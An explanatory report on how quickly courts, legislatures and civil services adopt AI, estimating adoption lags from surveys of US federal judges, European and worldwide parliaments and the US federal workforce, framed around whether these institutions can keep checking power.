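# How long courts, legislatures, journalists and civil services take to adopt AI

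## What is adoption lag, and why does it matter for checks on power?

Checking institutions are those that can expose, question, block or punish misuse of power: courts, legislatures, the press, and the parts of a civil service that audit, inspect and investigate. Most of their work consists of people reading documents, asking questions and writing up what they found, which takes weeks at best and often years. Artificial intelligence (AI) could let the people they check move much faster. A president's office with a far better AI system than anyone else's might draft several hundred orders in an afternoon, each with its own legal justification, and have the next batch ready before a court had set a date to hear the first challenge. A company under investigation might send investigators more documents than they could read, having already used its own AI system to search them for weak points.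 Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes the extreme case, in which a few people with exclusive access to such systems could seize control of a state.

Whether institutions that check power can keep up depends partly on how soon they use comparable AI themselves. Adoption lag is the time between a model (the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT) becoming available and an institution using it regularly in its work. It adds to an earlier delay, the release lag, during which developers have their most capable models, called frontier models, but outsiders cannot yet get anything comparable.

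Many people see open-weight models as a remedy if the danger is that a few companies or one government control the best AI, because these models would give everybody something similar. Anyone with suitable computers can download such a model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's permission. Konwinski (2026) supports this view in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing that a company that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as governor of the technology, and that its leaders' good intentions are no substitute for the broad participation that open science and democracy both rely on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the more modest point that open models may let more people use AI without relying on a few rich companies. Others doubt that openness does so much. Tech Policy Press' *Will Open Source AI Shift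 Power from Big Tech* calls the answer "more uncertain than either side admits". NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a US government report, points out that today's dominant technology companies rose in an era that embraced open-source software.

That debate is mostly about the supply of models, but a downloadable model doesn't help check power until someone uses it. An audit office has to find machines that may lawfully hold its data, work out which tasks the model suits, and then use it to detect a problem. An article from the policy institute Chatham House argues that only measures to decentralise "access to, and use of" AI can mitigate the concentration of power. Institutions may start using AI years after they get access to it. If a comparable open model follows the best closed one within months, and a court takes three years to use either, releasing the open model sooner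 does little for the court.

### From an available model to an effective check

Five things have to happen before a model helps to restrain anyone.

1. The model becomes available, so that outsiders can buy access to it or download it.
2. The institution approves and buys it. This usually means rules on permitted use, a contract, and a security authorisation, which is the formal finding that a product is safe enough to handle the institution's data.
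3. Staff or members use it regularly, say every week.
4. They use it for oversight tasks, meaning work that directly checks power, such as auditing spending, testing a legal claim or investigating an official.
5. Somebody acts on the result. A court rules, a committee holds a hearing, a newspaper publishes.

Adoption lag is the time between an AI tool becoming available and an institution using it regularly. The time to an effective check on power is longer. It starts earlier, when the leading actor gains the capability, and ends later, when a court rules, a legislature holds a hearing or a journalist publishes a story. A court whose clerks use a chatbot every day to tidy their emails has adopted AI by any ordinary measure, but it may be no better at testing what a government's lawyers tell it.

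Institutions can also stall between buying a tool and using it. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which describes a programme that has trained 250,000 public servants, notes that agencies are buying AI tools while their staff still need help understanding how AI fits their jobs and what the rules allow. Staff elsewhere use AI without approval, which is called shadow use. A reporter with a phone, for example, can start using a chatbot on the day it comes out, whatever the newsroom's policy. Shadow use can put an institution's staff well ahead of its official deployment, meaning the use of tools it has approved, paid for or supplied.

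"The courts use AI" can already mean at least two things, and a third is that the courts have rebuilt their processes around AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay on the US federal government from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this deeper kind of change from individual employees using assistants to speed up their tasks. One of its examples is a secure system that identifies government waste or corruption and reports it, with recommendations, to the responsible congressional committee. Such redesign probably offers most of the gain for oversight, and it is rarer than individual use. *Gallup: Half of Employed American Adults Now Use AI on the Job* (McGraw, 2026) relays the conclusion that AI helps many employees work more efficiently, but many organisations have yet to redesign their workflows or roles around it.

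The first official deployment of this kind of tool requires all the rules, contracts and training, while an upgrade only replaces the model inside a system that the institution has already approved and could take far less time. An institution that needed three years for its first chatbot will therefore not necessarily stay three years behind. But the first adoption is hard to speed up, even when someone else has a tool ready. A commenter on the copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the discussion site LessWrong objected to the idea of preparing tools outside government for use in a crisis, because officials would still have to get several levels of approval, go through procurement and train their workers, which might take as long as building the tools.

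### How to turn a survey into a lag

The lag for a first adoption usually starts at ChatGPT's public launch in November 2022. This makes it easy to calculate for official deployments. For example, a parliament that gave its staff an approved chatbot in November 2025 took 36 months. For an upgrade, the lag starts at the release of the newer model.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which are harder to use because a survey result gives the share of users at one date, not a length of time. If 30% of judges say they use AI, calculating their lag requires knowing when a comparison group reached the same share. If the judges reached 30% at date *t* and the comparison group did at date *u*, the judges' lag behind the group is *t* − *u*.

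The general public is a reasonable comparison group because people can use a chatbot at home without a procurement office's approval. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, has surveyed people three times about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code on request. The polling company YouGov ran each survey, with about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI in News?* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) reports the first round, and *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) gives comparable figures for weekly use in the first two. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) adds three more countries but calculates the trend from the original six. The American figure for 2026 comes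 from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026).

| Fieldwork | Months since ChatGPT's launch (approx.) | Weekly use, six countries | Daily use, six countries | Weekly use, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March to 30 April 2024 | 16 | 18% | 7% | 31% |
| 5 June to 15 July 2025 | 31 | 34% | 16% | 36% |
| 14 August to 28 September 2026 | 45 | 51% | 28% | 49% |

Weekly use across the six countries rose by a little over one percentage point a month in both intervals, so a straight line between the surveys gives a fair estimate for the dates in between. In an invented example, a survey in January 2026 finds that 25% of a country's legislators use generative AI weekly. The public passed 25% in about October 2024, so the legislators' lag is about 15 months measured against the public and about 38 months measured from ChatGPT's launch.

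The estimated lag is sensitive to the choice of comparison group. If those legislators are American, the last column is the one to use, and Americans were already at 31% when the first survey went out in spring 2024. The lag is then at least 21 months, and the data don't allow a more precise estimate. The Reuters Institute does not treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. Because the American line is nearly flat between the first two surveys, a two-point error moves the estimated date by almost six months, compared with less than two months on the six-country line.

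Differences in question wording can distort a comparison more than sampling error. In 2025, 61% of respondents in the six countries had used generative AI at some time, but only 34% had used it in the past week. Comparing the share of a profession that has ever used it with the public's weekly figure will make the profession look much quicker to adopt it than it is. The survey's online panels bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because they under-represent people who are offline and over-represent the well educated. The public's true share is therefore probably somewhat lower, which means the public reached each level somewhat later and the institutions' lag is somewhat shorter than calculated.

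The public is also a high standard to compare institutions against. The Reuters Institute estimates that generative AI has spread about three times as fast in these countries as the internet did in its early years, so an institution could trail the public by a year or two and still be quick by its own standards. But the average chatbot user is rarely the actor that courts and legislatures worry about. A company that builds frontier models has them before the public does, so an institution's lag behind the public understates its lag behind that company.

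### Vaintrob's argument that the gap will widen

Vaintrob argued in April 2025 that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. Part of the worry was that this could weaken checks on power. Companies that sell AI to government could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, and officials without their own expertise could not verify what those companies told them about testing and safety. The balance of power inside government might also shift, because a body that uses AI well can handle more work and may start to take on more responsibility while its counterparts do not, even if nobody planned it.

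The evidence for a gap was of mixed quality. Vaintrob reported that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. But according to Vaintrob's footnotes, AI jobs grew from 0.5% to 2% of private listings between 2017 and 2023 and stayed at around 0.25% of public ones, which makes the 2023 ratio closer to eight to one. Whichever ratio is right, listings show who is hiring specialists, and an agency can buy a chatbot without hiring anyone to build one.

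Vaintrob's survey comparison is weaker because it compares organisations with individuals. In late 2024, Amazon's cloud business surveyed 839 people who make technology decisions in federal bodies, education, nonprofits and health care, and 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Vaintrob compared this with a National Bureau of Economic Research report in which over 28% of American adults used generative AI for work. Some of those adults were presumably using it without telling their employer. Vaintrob acknowledges that results from different surveys are difficult to compare.

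By August 2023, federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts. The Department of Defense accounted for 82% of that, although it has historically made up less than half of federal spending on information technology. All other agencies combined had committed $118 million. This split may be the essay's most important evidence about checks on power, because the armed forces are among the things that civilian institutions have to check.

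Vaintrob also listed signs of progress. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, though some were only tests and many were not sophisticated. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for government.

Vaintrob's first reason for expecting the gap to grow is that the causes of slow adoption persist. Governments have too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems and legal burdens, and their officials risk blame for a failed experiment but gain little from a successful one. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, reportedly wanted the popular code editor Cursor but had to pick another product because Cursor's maker had no near-term plans to seek federal security authorisation. Companies, meanwhile, get early access to the best models and will lose customers to competitors if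 they do not adapt. The profits and experience they gain from one round of AI make the next round easier. Vaintrob also expects newer systems, such as agents that carry out tasks on their own, to be especially hard to deploy in government.

The remaining reason is arithmetical, and it holds even if government gets no slower. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of the best AI in use at time *t*, and suppose government is always a fixed time *L* behind. The capability gap is then *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*), which stays constant if capability rises by the same amount each year and grows if progress accelerates. For example, suppose the delay is two years and capability doubles every year. As the leaders go from 4 units of capability to 8 to 16, government goes from 1 to 2 to 4, and the gap grows from 3 to 6 to 12.

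How worrying this is depends on the task and on how capability is measured, and there is no agreed measure. In the example, government always has a quarter of the leaders' capability. If a task depends on relative volume, such as how many documents each side can get through in a day, a constant ratio means that things get no worse. Other oversight tasks, such as spotting a well-hidden fraud in a set of accounts, require a minimum level of skill. For those tasks, the institution reaches each level two years late, which is a bigger problem when actors are more capable, because they can do more in that time.

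Vaintrob named three developments that could stop the gap from widening: AI adoption becoming a top national priority, a long plateau in AI progress, or the government taking more direct control of AI development. So far the gap in individual use looks small, and the last two developments aren't needed to explain that. The share of public-sector employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025, according to Gallup polling that Smart Cities Dive reported. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* puts the private-sector share at 41% in late 2025. Frequent use was 21% in the public sector and about 25% in the private sector. At the public sector's rate of growth since 2023, that four-point gap is a lag of roughly a year.

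These figures include state as well as federal workers, so they are an imperfect test of a claim about Washington. They also measure individuals, and the data on organisations support Vaintrob's claim better. Gallup found that 37% of public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has sped up in recent years but that a handful of large agencies still account for most of the use, so power could still shift unevenly between public bodies, as Vaintrob described.

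## How long have courts taken to start using AI?

In December 2025, 37 months after ChatGPT's launch, 22.4% of the US federal judges who answered a survey said they used AI in their work at least weekly. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of judges, so the result doesn't just reflect those who were keen to talk about AI. Linna believes no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

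The researchers compiled a list of 1,738 serving judges. It included bankruptcy judges, district judges (who run the main trial courts), magistrate judges (who handle preliminary and smaller matters for those courts) and appeals judges, but not Supreme Court justices. The researchers emailed 502 of the judges, choosing the same share from each group, and 112 replied.

The first question listed twelve AI tools and asked how often the judges used each one for work. Jaitley and colleagues classified judges by the tool they used most often: 22.4% used one regularly (weekly or daily), 19.6% monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never. About 62% had therefore used AI for work at some point, but only about 25 judges used it regularly. Some answers were inconsistent. On a later question about tasks, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three judges who had reported weekly use. Counting those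 three as non-users would lower regular use to just under 20%.

Nearly four in five of the judges contacted did not reply, which is the survey's main weakness. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 15% to 30% for regular use, and the true figure could fall outside it because of non-response. If the 390 who did not reply use AI at half the rate of those who did, the share across all 502 is about 14%. At one and a half times the rate, it is about 31%. Jaitley and colleagues think the bias could go either way, because AI users may have been more interested in the survey but also less willing to reveal their use. Bankruptcy judges replied most often and also used AI a lot, but weighting each group by its true size changes little, giving about 22%, or 21% without the six appeals judges who replied.

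District judges matter most for restraining the federal government, since most challenges to its policies start in their courts. In the survey, 14% of them used AI weekly or daily, compared with 22% of magistrate judges and 32% of bankruptcy judges. The groups are small enough that the differences could be due to chance, but the survey provides no evidence that district judges use AI more than the others.

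### What judges use it for

The most common use was legal research (30% of judges), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. Judges reported slightly more use by the clerks and assistants in their chambers, with 39.8% saying that others there used it for legal research. This is probably an undercount, as several judges said they didn't know what their staff did.

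A few judges mentioned using AI in ways that come close to oversight, such as checking whether the cases cited in a brief exist or whether AI wrote the brief. But the survey had no question about whether judges use AI to check claims made by a government or a large company.

Judges prefer AI tools built into the legal databases they already know. The most popular, used at least once by 38.4% of judges, was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a long-established database of cases and statutes. By comparison, 28.6% had used ChatGPT, and only one judge had used Anthropic's Claude.

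This preference adds to the lag in a way that surveys of use don't capture, because a judge could use AI every day and still have a much weaker tool than the lawyers in the courtroom. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argue that new capabilities tend to reach general-purpose frontier products before specialised legal ones. When their research group looked for every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026 they compared Westlaw's tool with Claude Fable 5 on states' open-meetings laws. Claude made mistakes too, but its answer was substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of ten states. These are a few tests by one group, and the companies behind Westlaw and its rival Lexis have opted out of some other comparisons.

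### Are judges slow, or are courts?

Some 38% of judges said they used AI daily or weekly outside work, almost 16 points above their regular use at work. There was hardly any such gap among Americans aged 18 to 64 surveyed for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In August 2024, 24.2% of those with jobs had used generative AI at work in the previous week (NBER, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*). The figure for use outside work was 25.9% (extract in Digital Scholarship, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*).

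The judges' gap may be smaller than it looks. Of the 34 daily or weekly users who described their use outside work, about ten mentioned only Google searches or the AI answers that appear in them. Leaving those judges out reduces the 38% to about 29%, and the gap to about six points. Even at 29%, the judges wouldn't be slow adopters for their age. In mid-2025 the Reuters Institute found that 20% of people aged 55 and over in the six countries it surveyed used AI weekly, against 59% of those aged 18 to 24.

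Part of the remaining gap comes from lack of access. One judge described the judiciary's approved AI tools as "basically nil". Another's district would not get the tools until a pilot programme ended, and a third wanted to use the AI features in Lexis or Westlaw but was not yet allowed to. Other judges had access but chose not to use AI on cases, often because it invents citations. One wrote that publishing an opinion with invented citations would be reason to consider resigning.

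Federal judges largely set the rules for their own chambers. A third permit AI, including the 7.4% who encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice. Some judges who "formally prohibit" AI let their clerks research with Westlaw's AI, and some who encourage AI forbid drafting with it.

AI training is less widespread than the demand for it. In total, 38.9% of judges recalled court administrators offering AI training, and about three quarters of those judges attended. Among district judges, 16.7% had attended, compared with 40% of magistrate judges.

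### How many months behind?

The method from the previous section requires the date when a comparison group passed 22.4%, and that date differs widely between four groups. The US public was already well past that level in the Reuters Institute's first survey, in spring 2024. For people using AI at work, the date comes from the 24.2% that NBER reported. The other two groups come from Gallup's polling, which counts only employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week. Among white-collar employees, that share rose from 15% to 27% in the year to mid-2025. Among all employees, it rose from 19% in the second quarter of 2025 to 23% in August, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*.

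| Comparison group | What counts as regular use | Passed 22.4% | Judges' lag in December 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Any use in the past week, at work or elsewhere | Before April 2024 | More than 20 months | Reuters Institute |
| Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Use at work on at least one day in the past week | By August 2024 | At least 16 months | NBER |
| White-collar employees | Use at work a few times a week or more | About January 2025 | About 11 months | Gallup |
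| All employees | Use at work a few times a week or more | About August 2025 | About 4 months | Kemp |

The figure of at least 16 months is the most comparable, because it covers only use at work and counts people who use AI once a week, as the judges' survey does. Gallup leaves out people who use AI once a week, so its share reaches 22.4% later and the judges' lag looks shorter. The public's figure includes people who only use a chatbot at home, which makes the lag look longer.

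These comparisons are inexact because the surveys asked about AI differently. Jaitley and colleagues gave judges a list of products, including legal ones, while Bick and colleagues defined generative AI and gave examples. The revised version of Bick and colleagues' paper also reports weekly use at work of 23% in late 2024, slightly below the August figure, so the workers' share stayed near the judges' level for some months. If workers are counted as passing that level in the later survey, the lag falls to about a year. A reasonable estimate is therefore that judges were 12 to 16 months behind other workers, though the margin of error for the judges' share is wide. If their true share were 30%, they would be ahead of the average employee on Gallup's measure.

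Comparing judges with the average employee understates how far behind they are, because many employees work in shops, factories or hospitals, while judges spend their days reading and writing. In the last quarter of 2025, 40% of employees in jobs that could be done remotely used AI at least a few times a week, according to Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*. District judges, at 14%, were roughly where white-collar employees had been in mid-2024, a lag of about a year and a half. By August 2026, the share of all employees using AI that often had reached 32%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

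### Lawyers and litigants got there first

Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) reported that courts lag behind the lawyers who appear in them, though it found judges exploring AI for jury instructions and hearing questions. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up. The nearest available figure for lawyers is Kemp's for professional services, a category that normally includes accountants and consultants as well as law firms. In late 2025, 36% of employees in that category used AI a few times a week or more. This suggests a gap between lawyers and judges, but it can't be used to calculate a lag for lawyers alone.

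People without lawyers also use AI, and several judges complained to Jaitley and colleagues about their long, AI-written filings, which look sophisticated but are often frivolous and take chambers a lot of time to answer. AI can therefore slow a court down before the court itself adopts it. People without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2025, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which retells a Reuters report.

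Three appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, now use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural rules. The Ninth Circuit also uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. These official uses could free up staff, but they don't involve assessing anyone's legal claims.

### Official rules and pilots

Courts have generally issued rules before they supplied tools. The table counts months from ChatGPT's launch.

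| Court system | Official step | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | First guidance for judges | December 2023 | 13 |
| US state courts | Secure test environment | January 2025 | 26 |
| England and Wales | Private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat available | By April 2025 | At most 29 |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance | July 2025 | 32 |
| New York State | Interim policy for all judges and staff | October 2025 | 35 |
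| Los Angeles | Pilot of an AI clerk | February 2026 | 39 |

In the federal guidance, a task force that the judiciary set up in 2025 told judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check whatever AI produced. The judiciary did not publish the guidance, but described it in a letter to a senator after two judges admitted that AI had contributed to faulty orders. By September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, the task force had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and its chair expected more guidance within a year, InternetUA reports.

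State courts hear far more cases than federal ones, but there is less evidence on their judges' use of AI. In October and November 2025 the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state judiciaries, and its partners interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states. The interviewers had chosen early adopters, and all 13 used generative AI, according to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*. The interviews are therefore more useful for showing how far the keenest judges will go than how many judges use AI. The judges valued AI mainly for saving time, often on repetitive or administrative tasks, and all of them insisted that a judge must decide the outcome. If even early adopters insist on this, a higher share of users won't by itself bring AI into judges' decisions.

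NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes the test environment in the table, a private cloud service where court staff can try out generative AI. These experiments do not count as regular use.

California's Judicial Council requires courts to have a policy before they use generative AI, and most of the state's superior courts, which hear trials, now have one. But only about a dozen of the 51 superior courts that answered records requests from the news organisation CalMatters said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, according to its article *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). A court could be included in that figure even if only one person there used the tools.

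Los Angeles and Riverside counties went further by testing a tool from the start-up Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys were using it under a contract worth about $314,000, mainly to research, summarise motions and help with draft rulings in civil cases. Riverside paid $10,000 to give seven attorneys access. Even if the tests succeed, Los Angeles says it is "several months, if not years, away" from implementing such a tool. It will therefore take well over three years from ChatGPT's launch to adopt one, and possibly more than four.

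Courts seem to take longest to adopt AI for work that restrains the state. The Los Angeles contract allows tests on requests for relief after a conviction and on motions to suppress, which ask a judge to exclude evidence, for example because the police obtained it illegally. But the court says it won't extend the tool beyond civil cases until its leaders are comfortable. Two of its judges objected when colleagues suggested using AI on claims that racial bias had affected a conviction. Their caution is reasonable, since an error could keep somebody in prison, and one of them feared that colleagues would anchor on the tool's first analysis. However, such caution means that a court can use AI regularly without changing how it checks police and prosecutors.

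New York's court policy on AI covers any device that judges or staff use for court work, including personal ones, so it applies to unapproved use of AI as well as official tools (Getman, 2025, *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use*).

### England and Wales, Brazil and South Korea

The judiciary of England and Wales was quick to write rules on AI. It replaced its December 2023 guidance in April 2025, when it also drew judges' attention to Copilot Chat, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. An October version added more advice on confidentiality and a reminder not to put private information into public AI tools, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that the guidance suggests using AI for summarising long texts and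 for administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The English courts gave judges a chatbot sooner than the American federal courts did, but advised them against legal research, which is what American federal judges use AI for most.

The tool's availability is also weak evidence of how many judges use it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still describes an approach that "will be cautious but positive", with robust testing of the tools.

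Brazilian judges' use of AI has risen sharply, according to data from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts. Motta (2026) reports in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, so parties to a case will rarely know whether the judge used AI. The same could happen in California, where the Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document.

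South Korea's Supreme Court has taken the slower and more expensive route of developing its own sentencing model, trained on internal court data. Ho and Martin put the cost at more than $7 million. They doubt US courts could do the same, because the courts are short of technical staff and still struggle to manage documents.

Fast adoption of AI helps courts check power only if judges are free to rule against the powerful, as they recently have been in Brazil and South Korea. In April 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court, which is separate from its Supreme Court, removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. That September, a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. AI had no known part in either decision. In a country whose government controls its judges, the same tools might only help the courts process the government's cases faster.

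Adopting AI can also make courts more dependent on government and on suppliers. A justice minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the independent judiciary in England and Wales has its own procedures and policies on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). But senior judges work with the Ministry of Justice to adopt the tools, and the ministry is sometimes a party in their courts. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company with a case before a judge could adjust its legal strategy if it could see what that judge had typed into its product.

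They recommend a secure environment, run by the judiciary, where judges can compare models from several companies under contracts that protect their data. Stanford University built something similar by lightly modifying open-source software. Its system serves nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. At that price, cost is unlikely to explain the federal courts' delay.

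## How long have legislatures taken to start using AI?

In early 2026, 88% of the parliaments that answered a worldwide survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, said they used AI, up from 29% two years before. The 88% is a preliminary figure from the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarises a meeting of parliamentary officials in Rome that May. The final *World e-Parliament Report 2026* came out in November and draws on 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to Rey's *Governance, Data, Technology* (2026).

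The 88% is a share of institutions, so it can't be compared with the 22.4% of US federal judges who use AI weekly. A parliament counts as a user if one department has one AI tool, no matter how few of its members have used a chatbot. The 29% and the 88% may also measure different things.

The 29% comes from IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024*, which surveyed 115 parliaments and chambers between October 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the use it found was technical. AI transcribed debates in 20% of parliaments, helped with cybersecurity in 15% and translated in 10%. Only 3% used it to draft bills and manage amendments, and 3% to analyse submissions from citizens. Speech-to-text software is much older than ChatGPT, so the 29% is a poor guide to how many parliaments had adopted generative AI. In 2020, 10% of parliaments used some form of AI, and nearly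 all of that use was experimental.

For the new edition, IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025) asked whether AI was used institutionally, ad hoc by members, or ad hoc by staff. If a yes to any of these counts, a parliament where three members write speeches with ChatGPT would count towards the 88%. IPU's summary of the Rome meeting does not break the figure down. Parliaments' IT departments often fill in the questionnaire. They know which systems they run but can only guess at what members do on their phones. The questionnaire also takes five to ten hours to complete, which probably deters parliaments with few staff and little technology to report.

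### How many have official tools?

COSAC (2026) asked European parliaments a narrower question, whether each chamber had developed or adopted AI tools to support its work. COSAC is the conference of the committees that handle European Union affairs in the EU's national parliaments and the European Parliament. Replies were due on 9 February 2026, six days before the IPU's deadline. Of the 36 respondents, 17 used commercial or other external tools and 12 had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament had done both, so 27 respondents (75%) had at least one official tool. Four more were considering adopting one. The other five, the parliaments of Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia and both chambers in Romania, had no plans to.

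In IPU's 2024 report, a country's income was the best predictor of how advanced its parliament's technology was. EU parliaments are richer than most, so official use of AI should be less common worldwide than in the EU, yet the worldwide figure of 88% is 13 points higher. The most likely explanation is that it includes a lot of informal use. This is an inference, since the samples differ and COSAC's is small, but a poll from the same month supports it.

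The poll took place at an online seminar about IPU's six-level scale for parliaments' use of AI. At Level 0, a few people use AI informally and nobody oversees them. At Level 2, a parliament has pilot projects and early rules, and only at Level 3 does it deploy AI systematically. According to IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), more than 180 people took part in the seminar, and those who answered the poll split about equally between Levels 0, 1 and 2. IPU puts even the most advanced parliaments between Levels 2 and 3. Several participants may have come from the same parliament, and people who attend such a seminar are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. But the answers suggest that 39 months after ChatGPT's launch, most legislatures were still partway through their first adoption of AI, although people in nearly all of them were using it.

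### What the tools do

Half of COSAC's respondents, 18, used AI to draft or summarise documents. Sixteen used it for research, 14 used it for translation, and 11 mentioned transcription. The drafting and research counts are slightly high because they include the Czech Chamber of Deputies, which said it had not yet adopted a tool. Narrower uses include sorting amendments in both French chambers, tagging and classifying documents in the German Bundestag, and looking for unusual network traffic in the Dutch Senate.

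Only five respondents used AI to analyse legislative proposals: the two Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates, and Malta's parliament. Two, the French Senate and Malta's parliament, used it to track EU legislation.

These low numbers matter because national parliaments are supposed to check what their ministers agree to in Brussels, yet they get much of their information about EU proposals from those ministers. When a proposal is especially complex or important, 29 of COSAC's respondents ask their own government to explain it. Thirty-one use the government's input when they judge whether the EU should legislate on a subject or leave it to member states. Many also consult academics and other outside experts, and 16 have a dedicated internal team to analyse proposals. A tool that let committee staff work through a 300-page proposal themselves would reduce parliaments' dependence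 on the government, but one that only summarised the government's explanatory note more quickly would not.

COSAC also asked parliaments what benefits they had seen. Easier work processes was the most common answer, with 25 mentions out of 33, and time saved in drafting or research had 24. The survey did not list better scrutiny as an option, so it cannot show whether parliaments used any of the saved time for scrutiny.

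Parliaments started with little IT for overseeing national budgets. In the IPU's 2024 survey, 30% had an IT system of any kind for analysing the government's proposed budget, compared with 75% that had one for the calendar of plenary sittings.

### Money, skills or trust?

Senior officials from 23 parliaments in Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East attended the Rome meeting. They concluded that the main barriers to AI were "capacity first and funding second", particularly in smaller and developing countries. Most of their parliaments had added AI work to an existing job, and few had created dedicated posts.

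COSAC's figures show the opposite. Asked about the main challenges, 16 of 33 respondents chose budgets and seven chose a lack of technical expertise. In IPU's 2024 survey, which asked about digital projects in general, insufficient funding was also the most common answer, named by 59% of parliaments, while 48% named a lack of experienced staff.

Some of this disagreement comes from wording. The IPU's 2026 questionnaire has a single answer for "capacity/resources", which covers skills, budget and IT staff. A parliament that can't afford to hire an AI specialist lacks both money and expertise, and could reasonably report either. The membership also differs, since the EU's parliaments can recruit from large pools of technical workers and many of those represented in Rome cannot. The view that money is a secondary problem has little support, at least in Europe.

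But neither money nor skills was the most common answer in COSAC's survey.

| Challenge | Respondents, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or reliability | 26 |
| Data protection, legal or ethical concerns | 22 |
| Budget | 16 |
| No tools tailored to parliaments | 11 |
| Lack of technical expertise | 7 |
| No formal policy, or difficulty adopting one | 7 |
| Resistance to change | 6 |

Of the top two concerns, accuracy and data protection, better models should ease the first, provided that parliaments test them and don't rely on what they saw in 2024. The Czech Chamber of Deputies said its problem was the reliability of the answers it had got, and that it didn't need a tailored tool. More capable models won't ease concerns about data protection, which depend on where the documents go. Running an open-weight model on a parliament's own machines might, but it requires some of the money and staff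 that parliaments say they lack.

The Bundestag also complained that its own procedures do not reflect the general-purpose nature of generative AI. Offices usually approve software for a stated purpose, but a chatbot has many possible uses.

Twenty-five of COSAC's 36 respondents had trained their staff in AI, but only seven had also trained members, who question ministers. Croatia's parliament had trained staff despite having no plans to adopt AI tools, possibly because some staff were already using AI. Ten respondents had a dedicated AI team, 15 had made an existing department responsible for AI, three were considering a team and eight had nobody responsible. Those responsible usually coordinated tools and wrote guidelines, but they advised members or committees in only 12 cases.

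Parliaments with good technology don't always adopt AI early. The IPU's 2024 report ranked Slovakia's parliament in the top tenth worldwide for digital maturity, with full marks for its digital strategy and infrastructure. Two years later, it told COSAC that it had no AI tools, no plans for any, no AI training and nobody in charge of AI. The ranking relied on parliaments' descriptions of themselves, so it may have overstated Slovakia's digital maturity. It is also possible that the parliament could adopt AI fairly easily but has decided against it.

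### From first rules to general access

Dates for individual legislatures are harder to find than survey shares, but the available ones fall close together.

In March 2024, administrators of the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, citing the risk that it would send House data to cloud services they had not approved. Eighteen months later, in September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that staff would get Copilot.

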